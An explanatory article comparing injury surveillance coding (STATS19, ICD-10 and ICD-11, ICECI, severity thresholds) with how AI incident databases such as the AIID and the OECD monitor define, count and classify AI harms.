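# What injury surveillance coding teaches about building AI incident taxonomies

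## How injuries and AI harms become coded records

Injury surveillance is the routine counting of injuries and deaths by cause. Governments do it to learn which roads, products and habits hurt people, and whether injuries and deaths are rising or falling. To turn varied events into tables of totals, such as the number of pedestrians killed by cars or the number of falls from ladders, people and increasingly software decide whether each event belongs in the system, then pick a code for it from a fixed list. A rule called the case definition determines which events enter a database and what counts as one event.

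AI incident databases are newer and do the same job for harms in which an AI system played a part, such as a driverless car hitting a cyclist or a fraudster using a cloned voice. The people behind the AI Incident Database cite two American precedents, the records of the Federal Aviation Administration and the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, which covers fatal road crashes. Injury statisticians have spent decades finding out how such counts go wrong, and they can often estimate the size of the error.

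### One road death, three records

Suppose a van hits a pedestrian on an English street and she dies in hospital four days later. The police, the hospital and the coroner will each record what happened, though none of them does so mainly to produce statistics.

A police officer makes the first record by filling in a set of fields called STATS19, usually on a screen or handheld device. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualty statistics* (2025) lists 26 fields for the collision (place, time, light, weather, road layout), 22 for each vehicle and 14 for each casualty, plus up to six factors that the officer thinks contributed. These fields are part of a larger police form, which the force also uses to decide whether to prosecute anyone.

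The force sends the statistical fields to the Department, directly or through the local highway authority. Staff check them and send errors back. When nobody resolves a query about a minor field, staff typically set the inconsistent value to "unknown". They count the woman as killed because she died less than 30 days after the crash. Ministers use the totals to set road safety policy, and councils use them to compare their roads with the national pattern.

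The hospital's doctors write their notes to treat her. After her stay ends, a clinical coder translates the notes into codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the World Health Organization's list of diseases, injuries and causes of death. An injured patient needs two kinds of code. One describes the damage to the body, in her case perhaps a head injury. The other gives the external cause, meaning the circumstances that produced the injury, such as a fall, a fire or a car crash. The codes go into the national database of admissions and help determine how much the hospital is paid. If she had died in the road, there might be no admission record to code.

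The death certificate takes longer to become data. A doctor certifies most deaths in England and Wales, but a violent death goes to a coroner, an official who investigates and holds an inquest. The coroner sends the findings to the local registrar, who registers the death, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) turns the registration into data. The figures explained in the ONS's *User guide to mortality statistics* (2025) therefore count deaths by when they were registered rather than when they occurred. Of the 568,613 deaths in the ONS figures for 2024, 7.7% had occurred in an earlier year.

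Software does much of the coding (the ONS moved to a program called MUSE 5.8 in January 2022), but ONS staff always code inquest deaths by hand. They select one underlying cause from everything on the record. The ICD's rules require the underlying cause of an injury death to be the external cause, so in the tenth revision, ICD-10, the pedestrian's death is coded as V03.1 rather than as a head injury.

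That short code records who was hurt (someone on foot), what hit her (a car, pick-up truck or van) and where (in traffic). Each of these is an axis of the classification. Coders can use only the papers in front of them. If the coroner wrote no more than "road traffic accident", the coder has to use V89.2, an unspecified motor-vehicle accident in traffic, and the death isn't counted as a pedestrian's. V89.2 is a residual category, a code for cases that can't be assigned to a specific category. It is an "unspecified" code because the record lacks the facts needed to choose. The ICD also has "other specified" codes, for cases where the facts are on record but the list has no category for them.

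### One AI incident

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on a woman who had agreed to the use of an AI scribe at her first visit to a urologist. An AI scribe is a program that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the notes. The notes from her visit contained a false statement that she took illegal drugs. The event is now Incident 1695 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page lists the ABC story under 18 September, five weeks after publication.

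No officer attended the event, which reached the database because the patient spoke to a journalist and someone then submitted the story. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the steps that follow. The submitter enters the source as a "report", with its web address, title, author, date and full text. An editor searches for an existing entry on the same event and, if there is none, opens a new incident ID and writes a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. Four more fields record the system, its developer, its deployer and whoever it harmed. A second article or a later lawsuit about the same event becomes another report under the same ID.

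Editors record public allegations without investigating them, which is why the title of Incident 1695 describes the scribe as "reportedly" adding the false claim. An entry can include only what its sources report, so editors must not guess who made the software when a source doesn't name the maker.

Labels are added later, often by other people. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reported in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that 214 incidents had labels from a harm taxonomy (a set of categories) designed at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and 188 had labels from another taxonomy, on the technical causes of failure. The AIID then held a little over 750 incidents, so each taxonomy had been applied to less than a third of them. A separate project at MIT now uses a language model to label all the incidents in the database.

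Five weeks is not a long wait in this field. In mid-September 2026 the AI Incident Database also listed a Kansas police lieutenant's misuse of licence-plate cameras, which a local station had covered in October 2022. Another entry concerned an October 2024 knife attack in Zürich. The attacker had used ChatGPT in planning it, a link that appeared in the indictment.

### The four databases

The AIID depends on submissions. It held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, the figure used in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and 1,460 around the middle of 2026, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). It had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each. Most of these contributors submit articles they happen to come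 across, so the reading habits of a little over a hundred people shape much of what the database contains.

The OECD runs its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) with very little human involvement. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news intelligence service processes over 150,000 articles a day and supplies about 1,000 clusters of stories tagged with AI concepts. A small language model removes the irrelevant clusters. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, where harm happened, and hazards, where it plausibly could. Another model writes the summary and labels from three of the articles and checks the event against similar ones already in the monitor. The OECD puts the daily yield at about 10 events in one place and about 30 in another. By November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 incidents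 and hazards.

Each AIM entry includes a machine-written reason for its label, so readers can catch some of the mistakes. For example, an entry of 9 November 2026 on cybercrime in Hyderabad labels the event a hazard because no harm has yet occurred. But according to the entry's own summary, hackers using AI agents have already caused significant financial fraud.

AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, records disputes about a system as well as harms from it. It began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, according to the OECD's catalogue entry, *AIAAIC Repository*, and is now an open public-interest collection. Anyone can propose a case through AIAAIC's *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy* form, and reviewers check each proposal against a user guide. An undated beSpacific post, *AI, algorithmic, and automation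 incidents and controversies*, puts the collection at more than 1,000 entries, but that figure is probably well out of date.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID and uses a language model to label each one by risk, cause and severity of harm. The page for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 labelled incidents. The team has spot-checked the labels but has not completed a systematic validation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a first pilot, in which two reviewers and eight models labelled the same ten incidents.

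### What a recorded count is made of

A count from any of these systems, on roads or in AI, is a product of four numbers:

recorded count = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting probability × share coded to the right category

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as kilometres driven or conversations held. Multiplying it by the number of harmful events per unit gives the total number of harmful events. Reporting probability is the chance that a database records a case that meets the definition. The fourth factor is the share of recorded cases of one kind that coders put under the correct heading. Abraham and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues both describe the first three factors as mixed together in raw AI incident counts. The fourth matters when the question is about one kind of harm rather than all harms together.

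A hypothetical chatbot harm shows how little we can learn from a total. In the first year, people hold 10 million conversations, and one in 10,000, or 1,000, causes harm. Five per cent of those harmful conversations, or 50, are entered in the database, and coders put 40% of the entries, or 20, under the right heading. In the table, one factor is then doubled at a time.

| What changed | Conversations | Harmful per 10,000 | Reported | Coded correctly | Recorded count |
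|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 1 | 5% | 40% | 20 |
| More use | 20 million | 1 | 5% | 40% | 40 |
| More dangerous system | 10 million | 2 | 5% | 40% | 40 |
| More reporting | 10 million | 1 | 10% | 40% | 40 |
| Better coding | 10 million | 1 | 5% | 80% | 40 |

In each case, the published figure rises from 20 to 40. More people are harmed only if use or danger has grown. If reporting or coding has improved, 1,000 conversations caused harm, as before, and the record-keepers counted more of them.

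In practice, several factors change at once, sometimes in opposite directions. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, rose by two thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell by nearly half. Matching entries in the AIID rose from two to twelve. The estimates rely heavily on OpenAI's own figures, extrapolated to other companies' products, but even if they are far off, the sixfold rise in entries would still be a poor guide to the danger of a single conversation.

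The causes of AIM's recent growth are harder to separate. AIM listed 14,530 incidents and hazards when Mengesha and colleagues consulted it, and within months, by November, that total had grown by about 30%. More AI use or more press coverage could explain the increase. The OECD adds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

The probability that a harm is reported is itself the product of several probabilities. An AI harm gets into a public database only if someone detects it, recognises AI as the cause, makes a record and passes that record to someone who reports it; the report must then be picked up by the database and judged to be within scope. Mengesha and colleagues treat these as six filters in sequence. If half the cases that reached each filter got through, fewer than 2% would get through all six. A shocking chatbot reply in English that spreads on social media gets through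 the filters easily. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never produce an entry. Police records of road deaths in Britain, by contrast, are close to complete. Many lesser injuries go unrecorded, however, and drivers who exchange details after a crash need not report it even when someone is hurt.

The product of the four numbers is exact only if each case produces one record and the category contains no cases that belong elsewhere. AIM breaks the first condition when coverage of an event lasts more than four days, because the later articles tend to create a second entry. For the second condition, injury researchers distinguish sensitivity from positive predictive value. Sensitivity, the fourth factor above, is the share of a category's true members that coders assigned to it. Positive predictive value is the share of cases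 coded to the category that belong there. If the category includes misplaced cases, dividing the product by the positive predictive value corrects for them.

Several common problems in injury statistics affect parts of this product. Wrong codes reduce the share of cases coded correctly and add cases to categories where they don't belong, for example when an officer at the roadside records a serious injury as slight. Residual categories also reduce that share, since pedestrians hit by cars who are coded to V89.2 (unspecified motor-vehicle traffic accident) are missing from V03.1 (pedestrian hit by a car, pick-up truck or van in traffic). Unreported cases lower the reporting probability, and they distort trends when reporting habits change.

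Countries can differ in all four factors. International comparisons are meant to find differences in how much people drive and how often they crash per kilometre. But the police in one country may also hear of fewer crashes, or its coders may follow different rules, and a table of counts doesn't show which of these factors caused a difference. The Department for Transport therefore treats counts of road deaths as broadly comparable between countries, but does not use injury counts for international comparisons.

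## Deciding what counts as one case

Counts of road deaths are comparable between countries partly because most countries now use the same case definition: a death from crash injuries within 30 days of the crash. A pedestrian who dies from their injuries on day 31 is not counted.

### Thirty days after the crash

The one-month cut-off is a compromise. Most people who die of crash injuries die within hours or days, so a month includes nearly all of them, and the police can usually keep track of a casualty for that long. A one-year window would add a few more deaths, but officers would have to follow every badly hurt person for a year, and some forces would do that better than others.

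Countries used to count deaths over different windows. Spain counted people who died within 24 hours, France within six days and Italy within seven. Compilers of international tables therefore multiplied each country's figure by a conversion factor, typically 1.30 for a 24-hour window, 1.09 for six days and 1.08 for seven.

A conversion factor is an estimate of how many people die after the window closes, and that number changes with emergency care and the mix of casualties. Statisticians cut the French factor from 1.09 to 1.057 before France moved to the 30-day rule in 2005. Anyone who kept using the old factor would have overstated French deaths by about 3%.

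### Injuries that hospitals almost always admit

Non-fatal injuries range from bruises to paralysis, so a surveillance system needs a threshold for which ones to count. Hospital admission is a convenient threshold because hospitals keep good records, but it depends on hospital practice as well as on the injury. One hospital may keep a child with mild concussion overnight while another sends the child home. If a hospital opens a short-stay ward, its admissions rise even if the number of injuries stays the same. Cryer, Miller and colleagues warned in *Towards valid 'serious non-fatal injury' indicators for international comparisons* that such differences in the use of health services typically distort comparisons based on inpatient records.

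Colin Cryer and John Langley, injury researchers at the University of Otago in New Zealand, looked for an injury count that hospital policy would not affect much. *Measure for measure* (Cryer, Langley and colleagues, 2002) discusses another team's finding that two obvious markers of severe injury, a long hospital stay and a serious fracture of a long bone, worked badly. Both missed severely injured patients and included others whose injuries were less severe.

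Cryer and Langley's answer was to count only injuries so severe that almost any hospital would admit the patient. Changes in admission policy have less effect on that count. If hospitals admit a share *p* of the people with some injury, a policy change can multiply the count by at most 1/*p*. With no change in the number of people hurt, the count could rise fivefold for an injury that leads to admission 20% of the time, but by only 11% for one that leads to admission 90% of the time.

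The researchers identified those injuries using the ICD-based Injury Severity Score (ICISS). It starts from the survival rate of past hospital patients with each diagnosis. For a patient with several injuries, the usual method multiplies the rates. If 97% of patients survive one of a woman's injuries and 96% survive the other, her score is 0.97 × 0.96, or about 0.931. New Zealand's indicator included patients who scored below 0.941, so she would count as seriously injured, although neither injury would have qualified by itself.

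That threshold means an estimated probability of death of at least 5.9%. In the US CDC's June 2004 *Injury Indicators Update*, Cryer explained that the team chose it to make admission very likely, then checked whether the diagnoses it captured were plausible. Researchers later tested the assumption on hospital records from regions of Canada, Denmark and Greece, where the probabilities of admission for these injuries were 0.82, 0.89 and 0.90. Injuries assumed to "almost always" lead to admission therefore did so eight or nine times in ten, and changes in admission policy could still raise the Canadian count by up to 22%.

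The exact threshold for counting a case has to be published with the figures. Stats NZ, New Zealand's national statistics office, gave its threshold as a 6.9% probability of death in *Serious Injury Outcome Indicators*, a release published on Scoop. The release reported a provisional 2020 rate of 226.8 serious non-fatal injuries per 100,000 people. To compare that rate with one from 2004, a reader would need to know whether the threshold itself had changed or only how it was stated.

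Cryer had expected the new indicator to show fatal and serious non-fatal injuries following similar trends, since both involve a high threat to life. Instead, from 1994 onwards the rate of fatal injury fell while the rate of serious non-fatal injury rose. Better care may have kept some people alive who would otherwise have died, so that they were counted as non-fatal cases. A good threshold removes much of the effect of hospital policy, but it doesn't explain the trend that remains.

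AI incident databases deliberately set a much lower threshold. Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors that a corrected court filing, an unjustified account suspension or brief damage to someone's reputation may qualify. Most such events probably never reach a journalist. If the probability of reporting is 5%, as in the hypothetical chatbot harm above, more diligent reporting alone could multiply the count by up to 20.

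A severity threshold would be easy to try, since the MIT tracker already lets users filter incidents by severity across ten categories of harm, but it would work less well for AI incidents than for injuries. Cryer and Langley used severity only because severe injuries almost always lead to hospital admission, and severe harm involving AI is much less likely to be recorded as such. When a suicide follows months of conversation with a chatbot, for example, the family may never open the chat logs. A fatal crash involving a driverless car probably comes closest to the New Zealand standard, since police attend it and a regulator is likely to investigate.

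### Would two editors admit the same event?

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their working definition covers events that caused real-world harm and near misses that could have. The AIID similarly defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is implicated.

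Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions. Was there a specific event? Can the editor identify an AI system? Did the system help to cause the event? Was there harm, or a credible near harm? Is the evidence adequate? For causation, they suggest asking whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Near harm requires that something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot moving dangerously counts as a near harm if a worker cuts its power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

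Two editors would surely both count a driverless car hitting a cyclist as an AI incident, but they could easily disagree about a fraud in which the criminals used a chatbot to polish their emails, because nobody can observe how the fraud would have gone without the chatbot. Paeth and colleagues accept that such questions may be unanswerable. They also found that better definitions and examples reduced, but did not eliminate, disagreement between the people labelling harms for Georgetown's taxonomy.

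Even for events already in the AI Incident Database, it is often unclear whether anyone was harmed. The database's page on an early set of labels covers 100 incidents, of which coders marked 41 as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear or unknown.

In a related test, Mengesha and colleagues asked people to judge whether database entries matched a precisely worded question, such as whether an autonomous vehicle had caused injury or property damage. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa between pairs of raters was 0.56 for the vehicle question and 0.68 for one about chatbots and self-harm. For both questions, raters agreed more about what had happened than about whether the right kind of system or person was involved. The figures are rough because only three people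 rated the vehicle entries and four the chatbot entries, but agreement was far from complete even with a narrower question than the AIID's.

The OECD counts an event as an incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly led to one of four kinds of harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It counts an event as a hazard if it "could plausibly lead" to one of these harms. The hazard definition gives no minimum probability, so one editor might call a 1% chance plausible and another might not.

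AIM's language models classify an event from a summary and then classify each article about it. AIM gives the event the most common label among its articles, so news coverage can change the label. If two of three articles are about what might happen next, an event the models first labelled an incident becomes a hazard.

The table applies both sets of rules to five events. The AIID column follows the editors' guide. The OECD column is an interpretation of the OECD's definitions, not a record of actual entries.

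| Event | AIID | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless car hits a cyclist | Incident | Incident |
| A bank clerk stops a transfer to a fraudster using a cloned voice | Incident (near harm) | Hazard |
| A lawyer files invented citations from a chatbot, then corrects them | Incident | Unclear, as no listed harm plainly fits |
| A robot detects its own fault and shuts down | Usually not an incident | Hazard, if injury was plausible |
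| Researchers describe a theoretical attack that nobody has used | Issue | Hazard, if harm is plausible |

The AIID would count three incidents here and the OECD one or two. Adding the OECD's hazards would not make the totals match, because that category also includes events that the AIID leaves out or files as "issues", its term for harms that have yet to occur or be detected.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes AIAAIC's definition as covering a sudden event "that becomes public" and causes or potentially causes harm. Under that wording, a harm that stays private isn't a case, so nobody could use the definition to ask what share of cases the collection misses. The word "sudden" is also a poor fit for harms that build up over months.

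### Crashes, vehicles and people

A case definition also has to settle what counts as one case. Suppose a car pulls out of a junction in front of a minibus, and both drivers and six passengers are hurt. British police statistics record one collision, two vehicles and eight casualties. An engineer redesigning the junction needs the number of collisions, while an ambulance service needs the number of casualties. If minibuses became more common, casualties could rise while collisions fell.

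Hospital data can count one injury more than once when a patient is readmitted. The University of Otago's *Understanding NIQS Injury Data* describes a method that counts only the first admission for each injury and treats a later admission with the same injury date as a readmission. The method also excludes day patients, because the length of stay for less serious injuries changes with treatment practice. EHINZ, an environmental health data service, warns that its traffic injury figures show hospitalisations, not the number of people affected.

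AI incident databases record reports, incidents and victims. The AIID snapshot that Mengesha and colleagues used held 6,787 reports on 1,405 incidents, or nearly five reports per incident. A count of reports would largely measure press interest, so incidents look like the better unit.

An AI incident can have any number of victims. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly when the faulty components entered the process. It is just as hard to say when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. An editor could defend one entry for the whole scandal or one for each family. With one entry, the scandal adds no more to the incident total than a single corrected court filing does.

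Repeated failures raise the same difficulty. The AIID calls a distinct event a "variant" of a known incident if it involves the same system and has similar causes and harms. But Atherton and McGregor let editors open a new incident when grouping the events would hide important differences. They also allow an influence campaign and one episode within it to have separate IDs, and the same article may support both. This helps someone searching for the episode, but a researcher who adds up the IDs will count the episode twice. Sidhu and colleagues' list of open problems in the field includes how to treat repeated failures and harm spread over many deployments of one model.

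The AIID entries on chatbots and self-harm show how much the choice of unit matters. They rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. To find them, Mengesha and colleagues had a language model read each entry, decide whether it matched their question and estimate how many harms it described. Each 2024 match described one person's suicide.

Only six of the 12 were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three were reports of safety tests that had elicited dangerous replies. The other three were composite stories: a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a statement from OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of harmful chatbot personas on several platforms. Mainly because of the OpenAI statement and the persona assessment, the model estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025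 harms.

The researchers filtered AIM's entries to US events involving chatbots or generated content and certain kinds of harm. The model found eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed composite stories and duplicates, one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
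| AIID individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| AIID harms estimated from the entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| AIM matching entries | 8 | 77 | almost 10 times |
| AIM individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| AIM harms in those cases | 1 | 4 | 4 times |

Both databases show a threefold rise in individual cases. Their agreement is reassuring about the method, but the first year had only one or two cases, so one missed story could have changed the result greatly. The harm range is a much worse measure of the trend because it compares two deaths with figures from a company statement and a study of chatbot personas.

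Several of the AIID's 12 entries might not qualify under the current guide. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to leave out failures confined to testing, and to file aggregate studies as issues when they identify no particular events. A strict editor might have admitted only the six individual cases, which would have made the sixfold rise threefold.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a database with some double counting probably still gives a reasonable lower bound on harm, because so many cases go unreported. That is fair for the total, but it doesn't make the trend reliable. Duplicates and composites made up seven of AIM's eight matches in 2024 and 74 of its 77 in 2025, so they account for nearly all of the apparent growth.

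### Near misses and harms without a victim

A strict threshold that counts only injuries with a high threat to life would miss most of those likely to cause long-term disability. In *Severity in a Norwegian hospitalized injury material*, Madsen and Lund (2022) identified 177,663 Norwegians aged 25 to 64 who were hospitalized with acute injuries from 2008 to 2014. Only 2.4% had injuries with a high threat to life, but 20.6% had a high probability of long-term disability.

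Counting only hospital admissions misses some lasting injuries. Among children and young adults, hospitals treated between half and three quarters of permanently disabling injuries without admitting the patient, and most of those were hand injuries. The Australian transport statistics bureau BITRE therefore wants a national measure of serious injury to include cases above a threshold of either disability or severity.

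For AI, a threshold limited to deaths and severe injuries would exclude near misses, which can reveal a fault before it kills someone. It would also exclude harm spread thinly over many people. Paeth and colleagues give the example of YouTube recommendations that reportedly showed more election-fraud content to users who already doubted the result. Perhaps no single viewer suffered a recordable harm, but the effect on public life may still have been serious.

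These are good reasons to collect near misses, but not to add them to the count of severe harms. Near misses should be counted separately because their number depends heavily on how hard people look for them. If a hospital starts asking staff to report every error they catch in an AI-written note, the number of reported near misses will jump, even though patients may well be safer. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

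The databases already have some ways to keep the series separate. By late 2022, the AIID's review queue had a backlog of submissions that did not describe an event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) described the incident definition as "eventy", and the database gave these submissions a separate category, issues. AIM users can also filter incidents from hazards. But the AIID still counts near harms as incidents, and the 44 unclear cases out of 100 suggest that editors would struggle to separate them later. It would be easier to record "harm", "near harm" or "unknown" when an incident first enters the database.

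Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and platform data for harms that are very common, such as nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, and for those too private or widespread for individual reports. A survey of a random sample can find people who never spoke to a journalist or a lawyer, but it would miss those who don't know that an AI system harmed them, such as borrowers whose postcode lowered their credit score. To find those borrowers, someone has to examine the lender's decisions.

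## Choosing what each code describes

After an event meets the case definition, a coder assigns it codes. The people who drew up the code list have already decided which facts a record will keep and whether one code or several will hold them, which limits what anyone can count later.

### A cyclist and a van

Suppose a van turns across a bicycle courier's path on a city street, and the collision breaks her leg. ICD-10 codes the external cause as V13.4. The "V1" means that she was a pedal cyclist hurt in a transport accident, the "3" that she collided with a car, pick-up truck or van, and the "4" that she was riding the bicycle herself, in traffic. According to a note in the NHS's *External causes of morbidity and mortality*, the victim's own vehicle comes first because the designers saw it as the most important fact for prevention.

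ICD-10 codes an injury, such as a broken leg, in a different chapter from the event that caused it. According to a CDC document on the drafting of ICD-10, the drafters kept the two separate by leaving words for bodily damage out of the external cause chapter. They made exceptions for words such as "drowning" and "electrocution", which describe both the event and the injury.

V13.4 applies only to accidents. If the driver meant to hit the courier, the code is Y03, assault by crashing of a motor vehicle. Y03 doesn't record what the victim was riding, so she is not counted as an injured cyclist, even though she has the same broken leg.

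Such gaps are hard to avoid when one code combines many facts. ICD-10 has nine main categories of cyclist accident, each with seven possible endings (rider or passenger, in traffic or not, and so on), which makes 63 codes. Repeating them for five kinds of intent would take 315 codes for cyclists alone. Three separate lists could hold the same facts in 21 entries (9 + 7 + 5).

In 1998, injury specialists dissatisfied with the ICD's external cause chapter drafted a companion system, the WHO's *International Classification of External Causes of Injury (ICECI)*, with a separate axis for each main concept. Its core axes are intent, mechanism, the objects or substances involved, place, activity, alcohol use and other drug use. Five more modules add detail on transport, violence, places, sports and work.

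For the courier, an ICECI coder enters 1 for unintentional, 1.1 for transport, 6 for a street and 1 for paid work, then records the bicycle, the van and the traffic in the transport module. These values come from *Relationship between ICECI and ICD-10* (2004), an extract from the ICECI manual on the website of RIVM, the Dutch public health institute. If the crash was deliberate, the coder changes the intent from 1 to 3 and keeps the other codes, so the courier stays in the cyclist count.

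The WHO no longer maintains the ICECI, but it added the system's elements to ICD-11 as extension codes, which coders attach to a main code. The courier's main code is now PA02, which AutoICD API's *External Causes of Morbidity or Mortality* lists as an unintentional traffic event injuring a pedal cyclist. This code still combines intent, setting and the victim's vehicle, but it no longer includes the van. A coder can add the van with an extension code. Find-A-Code's *Dimensions of external causes* also lists extension codes for place, activity, alcohol and other details.

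| Fact | ICD-10 | ICECI | ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crash was unintentional | Part of V13.4 | Intent axis | Part of PA02 |
| The victim was on a bicycle | Part of V13.4 | Transport module | Part of PA02 |
| A van hit her | Part of V13.4 | Transport module | Extension code |
| It happened in traffic | Part of V13.4 | Transport module | Part of PA02 |
| She was at work | Supplementary activity code | Activity axis | Extension code |

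An ICD-11 record can therefore be more detailed than an ICD-10 record, or less. An ICD-10 coder has to name the other vehicle or choose a code for an unspecified collision, while a busy ICD-11 coder can stop at PA02 without recording the van.

### Intent against mechanism

Many users of injury data want totals that cut across ICD-10's codes, such as all deaths from firearms. ICD-10 puts accidental shootings, suicides and homicides in different blocks. In 1997 the CDC recommended a table that sorts the codes by mechanism in the rows and by intent in the columns. It was first drawn up for the ICD's ninth revision, and statisticians later adapted it to ICD-10. These are some of the rows that RIVM reproduces:

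| Mechanism | Unintentional | Suicide | Homicide | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearm | W32–W34 | X72–X74 | X93–X95 | Y22–Y24 |
| Drowning | W65–W74 | X71 | X92 | Y21 |
| Fall | W00–W19 | X80 | Y01 | Y30 |
| Poisoning | X40–X49 | X60–X69 | X85–X90 | Y10–Y19 |
| Motor vehicle in traffic, all victims | Various V codes | X82 | Y03 | Y32 |
| Motor vehicle in traffic, pedal cyclists | V12–V14 and V19 (traffic codes only) | – | – | – |

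Each row total counts all deaths by one mechanism, and each column total counts all deaths of one intent, such as suicide or homicide. The row totals are useful when intent is in doubt. If coroners became more willing to call an overdose a suicide, deaths would move from one column to another, but the total for poisoning would stay the same. State health departments also use this layout, as in the New Mexico Department of Health's *International Classification of Disease (ICD) Codes for Injury*.

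The dashes in the cyclist row come from the same Y03 problem. An analyst can use the matrix to rearrange facts that the codes contain, but not to find out that a person whom a driver hit on purpose was riding a bicycle.

The ICECI's designers also used the matrix to make their system comparable with ICD-10. They could not match the two code by code without copying the ICD-10 features they wanted to avoid, so they mapped both onto the matrix instead. Two classifications can differ in almost every detailed category and still produce comparable totals in the matrix's broader categories.

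Combined codes are quick to assign but rigid. Analysts can recombine separate axes in ways that nobody planned, but coders have to fill in every axis. Ahmadian, Salehi and Padidar (2021), in *International classification of external causes of injury*, found that coding all the ICECI's axes took an average of three minutes per patient for 322 injured patients at a large trauma centre in Kerman, Iran. At that rate, a hospital with 20,000 injured patients a year would need 1,000 hours of coding annually.

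Getting the facts was harder. The researchers interviewed patients or their relatives for up to ten minutes each, and those answers were enough to classify all but 25 cases under the ICECI. When they compared the interviews with the hospital's records, only one record in 322 covered all seven axes. The CDC tried a compromise for American emergency departments, a short version of the ICECI with the main mechanisms, intent, place, activity and a few other items.

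### A wrongful arrest in four taxonomies

AI incident databases mostly use separate taxonomies, each designed around one or two questions, and the AIID hosts several of them. Incident 72 in the AIID shows how they differ. In 2017, a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, whose software translated the phrase into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested him.

Coders who use the harm taxonomy from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) record what harm occurred and to whom. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* gives four requirements for AI harm: someone or something suffered it, there was a harm event or issue, the harm was directly linked to a system's behaviour, and the system was AI. The arrest seems to meet all four. Coders also separate tangible harm (observable injury, loss or damage) from intangible harm, and harm that has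 happened from harm that might happen. They also record details such as the sector and how closely a person supervised the system.

CSET's coders record separately whether each incident passes the four-part test, so users can apply the test or ignore it. The charts show 268 sector labels for all the coded incidents and 174 for those that pass. A researcher with a stricter case definition than the AIID's can use only those 174 labels without recoding any incidents.

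The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) describes technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor used the Facebook arrest as their worked example in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (2023). An annotator first identifies the system's goal, translation, from the news reports, then looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, including one in which a Chinese app translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur. The annotator uses those cases and some expert knowledge to infer how the system probably worked and then why it failed.

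Each GMF label is marked "known" or "potential" because companies seldom publish the technical cause of a failure. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were only "potential", and incidents averaged nearly four suggested failure causes each. The procedure is also partly circular, because if annotators blamed limited training data for one bad translation, the next annotator will see that label and may well choose it too. A tally of potential causes therefore partly measures what experts expect to go wrong, so only the "known" labels are safe to count as findings.

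The MIT tracker uses two taxonomies from the MIT AI Risk Repository. The causal taxonomy has three axes: entity (whether a person or an AI system caused the harm), intent, and timing (before or after deployment). The domain taxonomy has 24 subdomains grouped into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

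In the next table, the GMF labels are Pittaras and McGregor's own. The CSET and MIT entries apply those taxonomies' definitions to the facts of the case and are not official labels.

| Taxonomy | What coders record | The Facebook arrest |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Harm, victim and setting | Harm occurred: a wrongful arrest, probably a rights violation. Sector: communication, law enforcement or both |
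| GMF: goals | What the system was for | Translation |
| GMF: methods | How it worked | Neural network; distributional learning (inferring meaning from the words that occur together) |
| GMF: failures | Why it went wrong | Distributional bias; limited training data |
| MIT causal | Entity, intent and timing | AI or human; unintentional; after deployment |
| MIT domain | Area of risk | Discrimination, misinformation or AI system failure |

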